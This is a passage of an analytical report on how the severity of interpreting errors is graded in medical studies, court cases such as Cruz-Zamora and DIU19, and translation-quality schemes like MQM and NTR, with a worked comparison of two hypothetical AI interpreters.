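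Researchers have also compared figures with different denominators. Jackson and colleagues wrote that their 5% rate of clinically significant alterations was an order of magnitude below the 53% and 77% from 2003, and they credited the favorable conditions of their study. But their 5% is a share of utterances, while the older figures are shares of errors. As a share of alterations, their result is 5/31, or about 16%, which is below 53% by a factor of about three rather than ten. Their 5% works out to about 5 significant alterations per visit for Cantonese patients and 9 for Somali patients, whose visits contained more utterances, compared with an average of 19 in 2003.

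*Study: To minimize errors, rely on interpreters* (2012), a trade article for emergency department managers, makes a different mistake about the 2012 study. It reports that interpreters with 100 hours of training were associated with 2% of the errors, less trained interpreters with 12% and ad hoc interpreters with 22%. Those figures are the percentages of each group's errors that were consequential. Shares of all errors would add up to 100%, but these total only 56%, even with the 20% for visits without an interpreter.

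Among the trained interpreters in that study, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, against 33 for the others, and a smaller share of their errors was consequential. Multiplying each median by that share gives a rough estimate of about one consequential error every four visits for the better-trained group and four per visit for the rest. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Flores concluded that requiring 100 hours of training might have a major impact. The difference is large enough to take seriously, although it comes from 20 visits at two hospitals, and the better-trained interpreters may have differed in other ways.

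The choice of denominator will matter at least as much for software. Suppose an AI interpreter makes 5 errors in a visit, 3 of them consequential, and a human interpreter makes 27, 4 of them consequential. The share of errors that are consequential is four times higher for the software (60% against 15%), even though it makes one fewer consequential error. A fair comparison would count consequential errors over the same amount of similar conversation and report the share only as a supplement, if at all.

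### A comparison that looks firmer than it is

Nápoles and colleagues also tested whether the differences between their groups could be due to chance, using a model that adjusted for the length and complexity of the visit, the patient's age and sex, and some patients sharing a clinician. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of units containing an error divided by the number without one, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. All the odds ratios they print for professional interpreters are negative, although an odds ratio can't be.

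The printed numbers appear to be natural logarithms of the odds ratios, and the raw counts support this reading. Professionals in the room had 129 inaccurate units and 389 accurate ones, for odds of inaccuracy of 0.33. Ad hoc interpreters had 321 and 269, for odds of 1.19. The ratio of these odds is 0.28, and its natural logarithm is −1.28, close to the printed −1.25 from the adjusted model.

Professional interpreters had clearly lower odds of any error than ad hoc interpreters. The estimated odds were 0.29 times as high for professionals in the room (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.39) and 0.35 times as high for professionals on video (0.28 to 0.43).

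The result for serious errors is much weaker. The printed value for in-person professional interpreters is −0.06 (interval −1.05 to 0.92), which converts to an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.35 to 2.5). Their odds of a serious error could be anywhere from about a third to two and a half times those of ad hoc interpreters. The paper calls the odds "significantly lower", but the interval includes 1, so it doesn't support that. The simpler comparison of the three groups wasn't significant either (p = 0.14).

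The study had too few serious errors to settle whether training makes a difference to them. Three percent of 129 is about four errors, from five visits. The ad hoc group also had only five visits, so one careless relative could account for much of the sixfold gap in serious errors per visit. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't allow for some interpreters being consistently worse than others, because they didn't track which interpreter worked at which visit.

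### Whether two raters agree

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because two people who grade at random will sometimes give the same answer. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

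When the 2003 team first tested agreement on whether errors had potential consequences, using two transcripts, kappa was 0.57. Suppose each rater said yes for 63 of every 100 errors, the rate for the whole study. By chance, they would both say yes for about 40 and both say no for about 14, so chance agreement (pₑ) is roughly 0.53. A kappa of 0.57 then means they agreed on about 80 of every 100 errors.

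This level of agreement is tolerable for estimating an average, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. It is worse for deciding whether a particular error breaches a limit, especially when serious errors are rare. If each rater flags only 7 errors in 100, about the California rate for the top two grades, a kappa of 0.57 means the raters agree on 94 of the 100, mostly harmless ones. Of the roughly 10 errors that at least one rater flags, both flag only about 4.

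The researchers then refined their rules and graded the same two transcripts again, and kappa rose to 0.99. Clearer rules probably explain some of the increase. But people who have just worked through their disagreements over a set of errors are likely to grade those errors alike the next time, whether or not the rules would help them with new ones. A test on new transcripts would have shown whether the rules themselves improved agreement. Instead, one author coded the remaining eleven transcripts alone, so the 63% depends largely on one person's judgement.

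Jackson and colleagues had both internists separately code two of the study's visits, and reported complete agreement. At the study's average rate, two visits would contain between 10 and 17 significant alterations, and the study had excluded the kinds of visit most likely to make coders disagree. The result suggests that physicians who work together can agree on how to code routine visits, but it is little evidence that they would agree on visits involving a new diagnosis or a consent discussion.

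In California the two physicians graded errors independently and then met to resolve their differences. Discussion is a sensible way to reach a final grade, since one physician may spot something the other missed. But Nápoles and colleagues don't report how often the physicians had differed, and a hospital planning to use a single rater would want to know. The coders did not know which kind of interpreter they were grading, which protects against favoring the professionals. The blinding may have been incomplete, because an adult child who answers for a parent is easy to recognize in a transcript.

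Labaf and colleagues report kappas from 0.58 to 1.00 for their two physicians, but these are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The perfect score for omissions from Persian into Azeri comes from a single error. Omissions from Azeri into Persian also have a perfect score, although one physician marked 5 of the 13 as significant and the other marked 6, so kappa can't be measuring agreement on severity. It seems to measure agreement on whether errors occurred. The physicians also recorded only the number of errors, not the words involved, so matching totals could refer to different errors. For mistranslations from Persian into Azeri, one physician heard 3 and the other 6, and each called 2 significant, but the counts don't show whether these were the same 2.

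This last case also shows that raters have to find an error before they can grade it, and the two tasks need different skills. Labaf's team recommends that professional translators identify the errors and physicians then judge their clinical importance. Jackson's team partly did this by having trained interpreters who had not taken part in the visits translate the recordings into English before the internists graded them. With this method, the physicians cannot grade an error that the translators miss.

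Two of the California examples suggest why physicians might disagree about the same words. The Tylenol error got the highest grade. In another visit, a patient said that his chest did not hurt but that he couldn't breathe when he walked quickly, and the interpreter told the clinician that he had chest pain. The physicians graded this error as moderately significant. The grade is understandable because a clinician who hears of chest pain will probably investigate the heart, which errs on the side of caution, but the patient could also undergo tests he didn't need while the real cause of his breathlessness went uninvestigated. The rater has to judge what the clinician would do next, how likely that is, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time, usually with little evidence from the transcript.

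Agreement would probably improve if raters had more information, such as the patient's other medicines, or rules tied to facts that anyone can check. Raters would have less reason to disagree about whether an interpreter changed a dose than about whether the interpreter changed something that might matter. The rise from 0.57 to 0.99 is consistent with this. But such rules would miss the softened prognosis in intensive care, so a scheme based only on checkable facts would gain reliability by leaving out some of the harm.

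### From a grade to a patient

None of the six recorded studies followed patients to find out what the errors did, so the grades are predictions that researchers have had almost no chance to test. This literature would not reveal whether physicians consistently overestimate the danger of dosing errors, most of which pharmacists may catch, or underestimate the danger of an omitted warning. High agreement between physicians wouldn't rule out either bias, since two physicians can share the same misconception.

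Research on actual harm starts with patients who were harmed rather than with interpreting errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, cites a study of six American hospitals in which patients with limited English were more likely than English speakers to suffer physical harm when something went wrong. Jackson and colleagues quote figures in which communication problems contributed to 52.4% of adverse events among patients with limited English and 35.9% among English speakers. These numbers make it plausible that language errors hurt people, but they don't link specific interpreting errors to specific injuries, and the comparison includes patients who had no interpreter.

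AHRQ PSNet's *Language Barrier*, a commentary on a real mishap, says that very little research has examined language barriers as a cause of medical errors, so nobody knows how common such errors are. It also says that a bilingual pharmacist, an interpreter or translation software could have prevented the mishap. The link between language barriers and medical errors is hard to study partly because so many steps can affect the outcome. An interpreter's wrong instruction can pass through a pharmacist, a label and a relative before the patient takes a tablet, and any of these steps may correct it or make it worse. To trace the effect, a hospital would have to keep recordings, check what patients did at home, and cover enough visits to include a reasonable number of serious errors. It would also be obliged to warn a patient as soon as it found a dangerous error, which would change the outcome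 it was trying to measure.

Without that evidence, the scales are best suited to comparisons made under the same rules. If the same raters grade two interpreters on similar conversations, without knowing which is which, a large difference in consequential errors per visit is informative even if the raters are too strict or too lenient. This also holds when one of the interpreters is software. Studies such as *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* already report clinically significant errors separately from linguistic ones. The scales provide much less support for a fixed ceiling, such as "no more than 5% of errors may be consequential", that a regulator copies from one study and applies everywhere. Flores's interpreters in 2003 would have exceeded that ceiling by a wide margin, while the California interpreters, including relatives, would have come close to meeting it.

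## How courts decide that an interpreting error matters

A judge usually can't tell how serious an interpreting error is from one sentence, as a doctor can with a tripled dose, because the harm depends on what the two sides dispute. Pothier's Quebec master's thesis, *Perspectives linguistiques des erreurs d'interprétation judiciaire* (2025), describes a Canadian sexual assault trial whose verdict was overturned after the interpreter confused "two days" with "a couple of weeks" and "genital area" with "between the legs". The same errors might have made no difference if the two sides had agreed about what happened and when, and had argued only about consent.

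The disputed issue may also emerge long after the interpreted conversation. Suppose a witness tells the police that a car was parked behind a shop, and the interpreter says "beside". An auditor who graded the recording that week would have called the error trivial. A year later, security footage makes the car's position the central issue in the case. An error that looked serious can also stop mattering, for example when the other side concedes the point.

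Courts protect the defendant's ability to follow the proceedings as well as the evidence. *Court Operation* (2026), the Children's Court of Victoria's guide to its law and procedure, quotes an Australian appeal judge who called it an "elementary requirement of natural justice" that defendants understand everything the judge and opposing lawyers say. If an interpreter skips half of a prosecutor's speech, the evidence is unaffected, but the defendant can't tell his own lawyer what is wrong with the missing half.

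### How a question or an answer sounds

Some errors change the politeness, certainty or force of what someone said but not the facts. Linguists call these pragmatic errors, and they matter in court because jurors judge witnesses partly by how they talk. Susan Berk-Seligson, an American linguist, recorded Spanish-English interpreting in US courts for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990). She found that interpreters added and dropped courtesies such as "sir", inserted hedges, and switched between verb forms that assign blame and forms that avoid it. For example, a Spanish speaker can say "se me cayó", roughly "it fell from me", but the natural English, "I dropped it", puts more blame on the speaker.

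Berk-Seligson played mock jurors two recordings of the same testimony. The interpreter kept the witness's polite forms in the English of one recording and left them out of the other. Jurors who heard the polite version rated the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

Sandra Hale's *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004) reports similar changes in Australian courts. Interpreters often left out the "well" or "now" with which a cross-examiner signals disbelief, and they softened tag questions. "Well, you saw him, didn't you?" can reach the witness as "Did you see him?", the same question without the accusation. Interpreters also changed the style of witnesses' answers, and in Hale's experiments that style affected how competent and credible listeners judged a witness to be.

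Experiments with mock jurors are good evidence that an interpreter can change the impression a witness makes, but they don't show how often that change would decide a case. The jurors hear a short recording with no other evidence, usually don't deliberate, and rate trustworthiness, which is different from reaching a verdict.

In a clinic, an interpreter's alteration can be good for everyone, like the added explanation about funding that Jackson and colleagues counted as a benefit. In a trial, what helps one side usually hurts the other. If an interpreter adds a "sir" that the witness never said, the witness sounds better, and the opposing party can legitimately complain. A court auditor therefore can't excuse an alteration just because it helped the person who needed the interpreter.

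Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how interpreters convey a speaker's manner in remote hearings, and argue in *Specialised Experts in Court* that this still requires human judgement. Raters who work from transcripts, so that they don't know which interpreter is the AI, would miss the speaker's manner. To grade tone, they have to hear the voices, and a synthetic voice would reveal the AI.

### Fifty-five hearings in Barcelona

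Spanish criminal courts record their trials on video, so a group led from the Autonomous University of Barcelona could carry out the closest thing to a severity audit of court interpreting. The researchers picked 12 of Barcelona's 24 criminal trial courts at random and asked for recordings of their interpreted trials from January to June 2015 (Orozco-Jutorán, *A Mixed-Methods Approach in Corpus-Based Interpreting Studies*, 2019). Ten courts supplied recordings. The researchers transcribed 55 hearings, in which 45 interpreters, all from one agency, worked between Spanish and English, French or Romanian.

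The researchers looked at places where the interpreter faced a linguistic, cultural or legal difficulty, and graded each rendering as adequate, improvable or inadequate. An improvable rendering conveyed the message incompletely or in the wrong register, while an inadequate one seriously distorted it. They sorted the inadequate renderings by type and marked some omissions, additions and shifts of meaning as "serious", meaning they might affect the result of the case. Their totals for serious errors also include sentences that made no sense.

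In one example, a judge asked whether the defendant acknowledged the facts and agreed. The interpreter asked him in English, "Do you accept?" and then "And do you agree?" He said yes to both, and the interpreter told the judge, "Yes, he is guilty." Orozco-Jutorán classes this answer as a serious addition. The vague English question may have been the more serious error, because it left out what the defendant was being asked to accept.

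| Language | Minutes recorded | Interpreted aloud | Whispered | Not interpreted | Serious errors per bilingual hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 371 | 33% | 16% | 51% | 20.6 |
| French | 190 | 48% | 13% | 39% | 15.0 |
| Romanian | 555 | 22% | 17% | 61% | 25.7 |
| All | 1,116 | 30% | 16% | 54% | 21.1 |

(Orozco-Jutorán labels the figures for minutes as counts of untranslated speech per hour. But they add up to exactly 1,116, the total length of the recordings in minutes, and treating them as minutes reproduces the published averages.)

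The average of 21.1 is one serious error every three minutes, and Orozco-Jutorán calls it alarming. It applies only to bilingual time, which seems to mean the parts interpreted aloud. Those came to about 5.6 hours in all, so the count of serious errors was roughly

21.1 × 5.6 ≈ 118

or about two per hearing. The hearings averaged 20 minutes, of which about 6 were interpreted aloud. Two chances per hearing to change the outcome is still a bad record. Omissions were the most common serious error, at 8.5 an hour, followed by shifts of meaning at 7.1. About 13% of all inadequate renderings were serious.

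To test the grading scheme, several experts separately marked the same 18 hearings, and the researchers adjusted the scheme where the results differed. Orozco-Jutorán writes that the remaining differences would be very small and concerned which type of inadequate rendering an error was. But the scheme treats serious and ordinary omissions as separate types, so some of that disagreement may have been about severity. The chapter gives no kappa that would show whether it was.

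The scheme also defines every change of register as only "improvable", so it can never count as serious, even if it makes a frightened witness sound insolent. About 45 times an hour, interpreters gave advice or warnings, answered for the defendant or asked questions of their own. The researchers counted these interventions separately and did not grade them by severity, though some could matter more than a dropped phrase.

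These findings come from one city and one agency in 2015, and Orozco-Jutorán wants other researchers to repeat the study elsewhere. The "serious" ratings are also researchers' predictions, like the physicians' grades in the hospital studies. The group did not test whether a correct rendering would have changed the judgment.

Pothier collected 37 interpreting errors that courts or journalists had already noticed. They came from Quebec courts and Canadian federal bodies, especially those that decide immigration cases. She sorted the errors by whether they were consequential and by which part of language went wrong. Pragmatic errors and errors of meaning appear in both the consequential and non-consequential groups, so, as in hospitals, an error's linguistic type doesn't determine whether it has consequences. Her method can't yield an error rate, because a mistake that nobody complained about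 is unlikely to appear in court records or the press.

### When an error is material

The High Court of Australia has accepted that perfect interpretations "do not exist". In a 2021 judgment quoted by the Children's Court of Victoria, it also rejected the old description of the interpreter as a "translating machine". In 1960, judges of the same court had compared the interpreter's work to that of an electrical instrument. Since some errors are inevitable, a court has to decide which ones can justify overturning a decision, and the answer depends partly on the right at stake. Where the law requires a fair hearing, the court asks whether the mistranslation caused "practical injustice". Where a statute requires specific steps, the court asks whether the mistranslation meant one of them was not carried out.

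A material error is one that could have affected the decision or the fairness of the hearing. In Australia, a person challenging a government decision must show that it could realistically have been different without the error, but need not show that it would have been. Judges describe this as a low threshold. The test resembles the hospital raters' question about potential harm, except that the judge already knows the decision and often has written reasons for it.

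Justice O'Sullivan's judgment in *DIU19 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026) shows how a long list of errors can fail even this test. An Albanian-born man with Italian citizenship had asked Australia to protect him and his family. He said political enemies in Albania had connections to Italian gangs, so the family would not be safe in Italy either. A tribunal refused in 2019, after a hearing at which he gave most of his evidence through an Albanian interpreter. A second interpreter, with 29 years' experience, later checked the recording and found numerous errors.

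In one of the errors, the interpreter left out an offer of an adjournment. The tribunal had asked about conflicting information on whether the man owned property in Italy, and told him that he could ask for an adjournment. The family argued that he would have accepted, come back with a competent interpreter and seemed more credible on everything. O'Sullivan rejected this because the offer concerned property, and the tribunal had believed him about property anyway. Many of the other errors concerned events in Albania, and the tribunal had accepted much of his story about those too. He lost because it did not believe that he was in danger in Italy.

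The reasoning is sound for the property question but less convincing for credibility. The tribunal had called parts of the man's evidence vague, speculative and inconsistent, but a poor interpreter can make a clear account sound that way. The courts were satisfied that the "gist" of his case had come through. Gist is a reasonable test of whether someone managed to state a claim, but an interpreter can add or drop hedges and hesitations without changing the gist.

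*DIU19* contains most of the reasons courts give for finding that interpreting errors did no harm. The interpreter conveyed the substance, the tribunal also had written submissions, and the clearest error concerned a point on which the man had won. His migration adviser sat through the three-hour hearing without raising a concern about its fairness, though this last reason is weak unless the adviser understood Albanian. Judges can weigh errors together as well as singly, and frequent or continuous errors make it easier to conclude that a hearing was unfair. O'Sullivan considered these errors together and still found them immaterial.

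Under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, federal courts in the United States disregard "harmless" errors, meaning those that do not affect "substantial rights". If the error violated the Constitution, *Chapman v. California* (1967) generally requires the prosecution to show beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless. But a defendant who did not object at the trial usually faces a stricter test on appeal. People who need an interpreter will find it hard to object in time, because they can't compare what was said with the interpretation.

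### Two hundred errors and a corrected transcript

The Victorian trial that Hale's university cited as a warning shows what a court can do when someone finds the errors early. The accused faced 12 charges, seven of them for aggravated servitude, over his alleged treatment of his then wife and their six children. She gave evidence through a court-appointed Arabic interpreter. The judge discharged the first jury for unrelated reasons, and the court recorded her evidence for a later one. *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors* (Robbie, 2026) reports that the defence then hired a second interpreter, who found more than 200 omissions, additions and mistranslations.

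The defence said that about 100 of these were prejudicial, and put 43 passages to the judge. In one, the witness was interpreted as saying that the accused hit one of her children with a metal bar, but in the corrected version he hit the television. The defence also objected that, overall, the interpreted evidence made her seem "completely unaware" of what was going on around her, while the corrected evidence suggested that she had some understanding of it. In a servitude case, that difference could matter as much as the error about the metal bar, although no single mistranslated word accounts for it.

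Justice Champion agreed that the errors had disadvantaged the accused, who had lost opportunities to cross-examine the witness and to pursue lines of enquiry, according to extracts of the ruling published by the Children's Court of Victoria. He nevertheless refused to exclude any of the witness's evidence, because he thought that careful instructions to the jury could cure the disadvantage. The jury would receive her evidence with a corrected transcript that restored what the interpreter had left out, marked added words for the jury to disregard, and replaced the wrong renderings with agreed ones.

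The defence wanted Champion to admit or exclude the evidence as a whole. Robbie reports that he ruled instead that each error had to be assessed on its own merits and in context, since different errors can have vastly different consequences. This is close to a severity audit with a judge as the rater. The count fell from more than 200 errors to about 100 and then to 43, and Champion didn't exclude evidence over any of them. He could be lenient because the new jury had not yet reached a verdict and the original Arabic was on a recording, so his rulings don't show that all 200 errors had zero severity. A mistranslated dose can't be undone after the patient has swallowed it, and a false report of a man beating his child is much harder to correct once a jury has convicted him.

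Instructions may not cure everything, either. The corrected transcript fixes the words, but the lawyers had already based their follow-up questions on the wrong answers. Champion acknowledged that loss and judged it manageable.

### "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

A single machine translation in Kansas had more serious legal consequences than the 200 errors in Victoria. Judge Carlos Murguia's opinion in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) describes a traffic stop at about 3 a.m. in September 2017. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and the state trooper spoke no Spanish. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. The trooper testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed to his eyes and then at the car. He took Cruz-Zamora's answer as consent and found about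 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Google Translate turns "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", but "buscar" means to look for something. When a professional interpreter put the Spanish back through the software, it came out as "Can I find the car". She told the court that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question the trooper meant to ask. A second interpreter said that a Spanish speaker would not normally use those words to ask to search inside a car. Back-translation can introduce its own errors, but both interpreters also found the Spanish wording odd.

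A rater who saw only the two sentences might well call this error minor, because a listener could guess the meaning, especially from someone pointing at the car. Judge Murguia also knew that Cruz-Zamora had indicated nine times during the stop that he didn't understand a question. Immediately before his "yeah, go", Cruz-Zamora had said something about looking for an item in front of the car, and then that he didn't understand. Nobody had recorded what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, so Murguia could not tell which question the "yeah" answered. The government had to prove consent that was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and it had not. Murguia suppressed the drugs, so prosecutors could not use them as evidence.

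The government's fallback argument was that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith. It pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter's accuracy either. Murguia replied that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when more reliable options existed. The trooper had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, though he hadn't known that one was available. Murguia's distinction is based on what is at stake, like the ones hospitals are trying, and it doesn't depend on an error rate. The software has changed a great deal since 2017, but a small error in a request for consent can still decide the case.

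Other courts have reached different results on nearly the same words. In *Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case that Murguia discusses, an officer looked up the translation and asked "Puedo buscar?" The judge conceded that this was not legally precise but admitted the evidence. That officer had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. In a later case involving a suspect named Ramirez-Mendoza, the software used the verb "registrar". According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the judge was not convinced that the translation was accurate, partly because the government offered no evidence that "registrar" means to search. "Registrar" does mean to search, and it is the more natural verb for searching a car. The prosecution lost even though its translation was better than the one in *Salas Antuna*. These rulings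 depended on what each side could prove about the conversation, so a list of severe mistranslations compiled from them would contain some good translations.

*Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, a Pennsylvania case, depended more on gestures. In December 2018 a trooper stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates for following a truck too closely, and the two passed a phone running Google Translate back and forth. The trooper returned Carmenates's documents and asked if he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates agreed. At the car, the trooper pointed at a duffel bag and Carmenates took it out, then the trooper pointed again and Carmenates opened it. The bags held marijuana. The trial judge found the consent invalid, citing the language barrier, the length of the stop, the cold, and the trooper's failure to tell Carmenates that he could refuse.

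Three appeal judges reversed that decision in September 2020. McLaughlin's opinion in *Com. v. Carmenates* (2020) gives the most weight to the fact that Carmenates understood what the trooper wanted and opened the bag without complaint. But pointing at a bag can mean either "May I look in that?" or "Open it." Carmenates testified that he thought he was following orders and could not refuse. The panel held that his private belief was not decisive, because the test is objective and the trooper had not behaved coercively. In Kansas, Murguia also could not tell whether the driver was granting a request or obeying a command, but he ruled the other way.

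The full court later issued its own opinion in *Carmenates*, in 2021, so the panel's reasoning is better evidence of how judges can differ than of Pennsylvania law. The trial judge and the panel had the same testimony but disagreed about whether the man had consented, much as two physicians can disagree about the same omission.

### Errors that never reach an appeal

Appeals include only errors that left a trace, which is one objection to a severity scale for courts that treats an error as grave if judges have overturned a decision because of it. In Barcelona, interpreters whispered to the defendant for 16% of the trial time, out of range of the microphones, and interpreted aloud for 30%, so about a third of the interpreting could not be checked. The whispered interpreting was meant to let the defendant follow the trial, while testimony was more likely to be recorded. An appeal court would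 therefore see too few errors, and an unrepresentative selection of them.

Someone also has to notice the error. Pothier describes a Virginia court where an interpreter told a Spanish speaker accused of a traffic violation that the charge was "violación", which means rape. The mistake came to light because he panicked, but a less absurd one might have gone unnoticed. In Victoria, the errors emerged because the defence hired a second interpreter to check the evidence. Pothier found few documented errors in Canada and asks whether errors are rare or nobody discloses them, which a count of appeals can't determine.

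Ireland's Court of Appeal found "serious, and potentially far-reaching, inaccuracies" in the interpreting at the 2019 trial of a couple convicted over the genital mutilation of their daughter. It set aside the convictions in 2021, after an appeal that also challenged the medical evidence. According to an RTÉ report republished by the Professional Interpreters Alliance (2025), the interpreter had assisted in more than 240 other cases and continued to work in criminal proceedings until December 2023. The report contains no evidence that the interpreting in those cases was bad. But an appeal examines one trial, and finding grave interpreting errors there does not by itself lead anyone to check the interpreter's other cases.

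Even a perfect record of appeals would make a poor severity scale, because a finding of harmless error often depends more on the other evidence than on the interpreting. Suppose an interpreter wrongly has a defendant admitting that he was at the scene. If the police also have his fingerprints and a clear video, an appeal court may call the error harmless. The same error could lead to a conviction in a case where the defense rests on an alibi. An auditor deciding whether to keep using that interpreter or software needs to grade the error across the cases it might occur in, which the appeal court had no reason to do.

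Court judgments are more useful for identifying the moments when a small error can be grave. In the cases here, those moments include requests for consent, admissions, offers of more time, and statements about who did what to whom. An auditor could mark such passages in a transcript before grading any errors, so that raters would have more than a general sense of seriousness to agree on. The list would still be least helpful for errors in tone and in what the interpreter whispered to the defendant.

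## How much one grave error should count against many slight ones

After raters grade the errors in a set of recordings, an auditor has to combine the grades into an overall judgment of the interpreter. To do this, the auditor must decide how many trivial errors are as bad as one that could kill somebody. The translation industry's standard method for this can give a bad answer in ordinary cases.

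### Penalty points for translations

The industry's scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer marks each error in a sample of text, records its type, such as omission or mistranslation, and assigns a severity level. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four levels in version 2.0:

- Neutral: a matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
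- Minor: an error with a limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is.
- Major: an error that seriously affects either.
- Critical: an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

The default multipliers are 0, 1, 5 and 25. The score is again a weighted sum divided by the amount of material, with an extra weight for each error type (normally 1):

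penalty points per 1,000 words = 1,000 × Σ (errors × severity multiplier × type weight) / words

The client decides in advance how many points are acceptable. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translation accepts 5 points per 1,000 words, and a buyer of technical help that users write for each other accepts 28. A critical error counts for 25 points, so the second buyer would accept one in every 1,000 words. Even the legal buyer, whose limit is stricter, would accept one in a 5,000-word text that had no other errors. Many quality systems prevent this by failing any text that contains a critical error.

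Lommel and colleagues want the multipliers to rise exponentially because risk rises with severity, but they leave the numbers to the user. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, explains that people validate a scoring scheme by how well it predicts experts' judgments of a translation. That test is sensible for a company buying user manuals, but a hospital would want to know whether the score predicts injuries.

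MQM's neutral level also suits hospitals poorly, because it carries no penalty for errors that are not the translator's fault. If a noisy ward makes an AI interpreter hear "fifty" for "fifteen", the patient gets the wrong dose even if the developer has a good excuse. An audit meant to protect patients should count that error in full and record the noise separately.

### Live subtitles get gentler weights

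MQM is for written text. A closer relative of interpreting is live subtitling into another language, where a subtitler listens to a programme and speaks a translation into speech recognition software. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, propose a score for it, the NTR model:

accuracy = (N − T − R) / N × 100%

The NTR model scores subtitles by subtracting penalties for translation errors and for words that the software misrecognised from the number of words in the subtitles, then dividing the result by that number. Subtitles need 98% to pass. The penalty is 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. A critical error therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one, compared with 25 times in MQM.

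In Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's worked example, a student subtitled a passage from *The Shawshank Redemption* into Spanish. The narrator says that the warden "deprived us of his company", but the subtitle read "you left". They grade this error as critical because viewers would take the false statement for the real one. With this error and three lesser ones, the 162-word passage scores 98.76%, and they judge its quality "good". With three critical errors and no others, it would score 98.15% and still pass. But they let the evaluator's written assessment override the score, so a conscientious evaluator could fail such a passage.

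That leniency is reasonable for a film, but the weights would need to change in a clinic. Alonso-Bacigalupe has discussed the model in connection with simultaneous interpreting, and Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker themselves think it may suit other kinds of interpreting that turn speech into text.

One of the subtitling rules would also need to change. Leaving three ingredients out of a recipe carries a penalty of 0.75, while leaving out the entire sentence carries only 0.5, on the reasoning that viewers who never see the recipe can't follow an incorrect version of it. But a patient who isn't told how to take a medicine may still take it, and do so incorrectly.

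The subtitling scheme's definition of a critical error is more useful than its weights. An error is critical if it is false, misleading and plausible in context, as when "15%" becomes "50%". Garbled subtitles count for less because viewers can see that something has gone wrong. An AI interpreter's mistakes can be as hard to spot as a wrong percentage, so a hospital scheme could sensibly give extra weight to errors the listener cannot notice. It would also have to consider consequences, since an error such as "you left" is plausible and false but would rarely injure anyone.

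### Ten times the critical errors and a better score

Suppose a hospital tests two AI interpreters on similar visits and scores them with MQM's default multipliers.

| Per 1,000 visits | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor errors (1 point each) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Major errors (5 points each) | 500 | 500 |
| Critical errors (25 points each) | 2 | 20 |
| Total penalty points | 22,550 | 13,000 |

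System B scores much better, although it makes ten times as many critical errors. In a hospital with 50,000 interpreted visits a year, choosing B over A would mean 1,000 critical errors instead of 100. The NTR weights also favor B, with 2,770 points against 5,252 for A.

A pass mark can make this worse. Judging by the error rates, the pediatric visits that Flores and colleagues taped for their 2003 study were roughly 4,000 words each. At that length, A has about 5.6 points per 1,000 words and B about 3.3. If the hospital used the legal buyer's limit of 5, it would reject A and approve B.

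The two systems make the same number of major errors, so those cancel out. A has 10,000 more minor errors and B has 18 more critical ones. If a minor error counts as 1, the weight at which the two systems tie is

w = (20,000 − 10,000) / (20 − 2) ≈ 556

A wins only if a critical error weighs more than 556 minor ones. Most people would probably say that a potentially fatal dosing error is worse than 556 dropped pleasantries, but a hospital that uses the default multipliers treats it as no worse than 25.

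The figure of 556 depends entirely on the error counts. If A made 11,000 minor errors instead of 20,000, the tie would come at about 56. If it made 100,000, the tie would come at 5,000. However high the weight, a large enough difference in minor errors can outweigh a difference in critical ones, so an auditor can't permanently solve the problem by raising the weight above 25.

Lommel and colleagues discuss another problem with adding up points. A large buyer of translations told them that one major mistranslation might be enough to fail a single page, but that a seven-page text should fail at three or four, rather than seven. Readers lose patience as errors accumulate, so Lommel and colleagues propose a score that gets stricter as the text gets longer. Simple addition suits hospital visits better, because each error usually affects a different patient, and the seventh patient is no worse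 off because errors also affected six others. A trial is more like a long document, since one jury hears all the errors, which together can give it a false picture of a witness.

### Weights based on harm

The most direct way to fix the weights is to set each one to the probability that an error of that grade leads to a serious injury. If an auditor knew those probabilities, the score would be the expected number of serious injuries.

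Suppose that a critical error causes a serious injury 1 time in 10, a major error 1 time in 500 and a minor error 1 time in 100,000. Per 1,000 visits, the expected injuries are

A: 20,000/100,000 + 500/500 + 2/10 = 1.4

B: 10,000/100,000 + 500/500 + 20/10 = 3.1

A is now clearly better. These probabilities imply that a critical error weighs 10,000 times as much as a minor one, far more than any of the usual weights allow. But the probabilities are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If a minor error injured someone 1 time in 1,000, A would cause about 21 injuries and B about 13. With the other figures unchanged, A ranks better only if minor errors cause a serious injury less often than about 1 time in 5,600. How often they do is at least a factual question, but nobody has the data to answer it.

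Hospitals already have a scale for what happens to patients after a medication error. NCC MERP (2022), the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, publishes an index with nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
| --- | --- |
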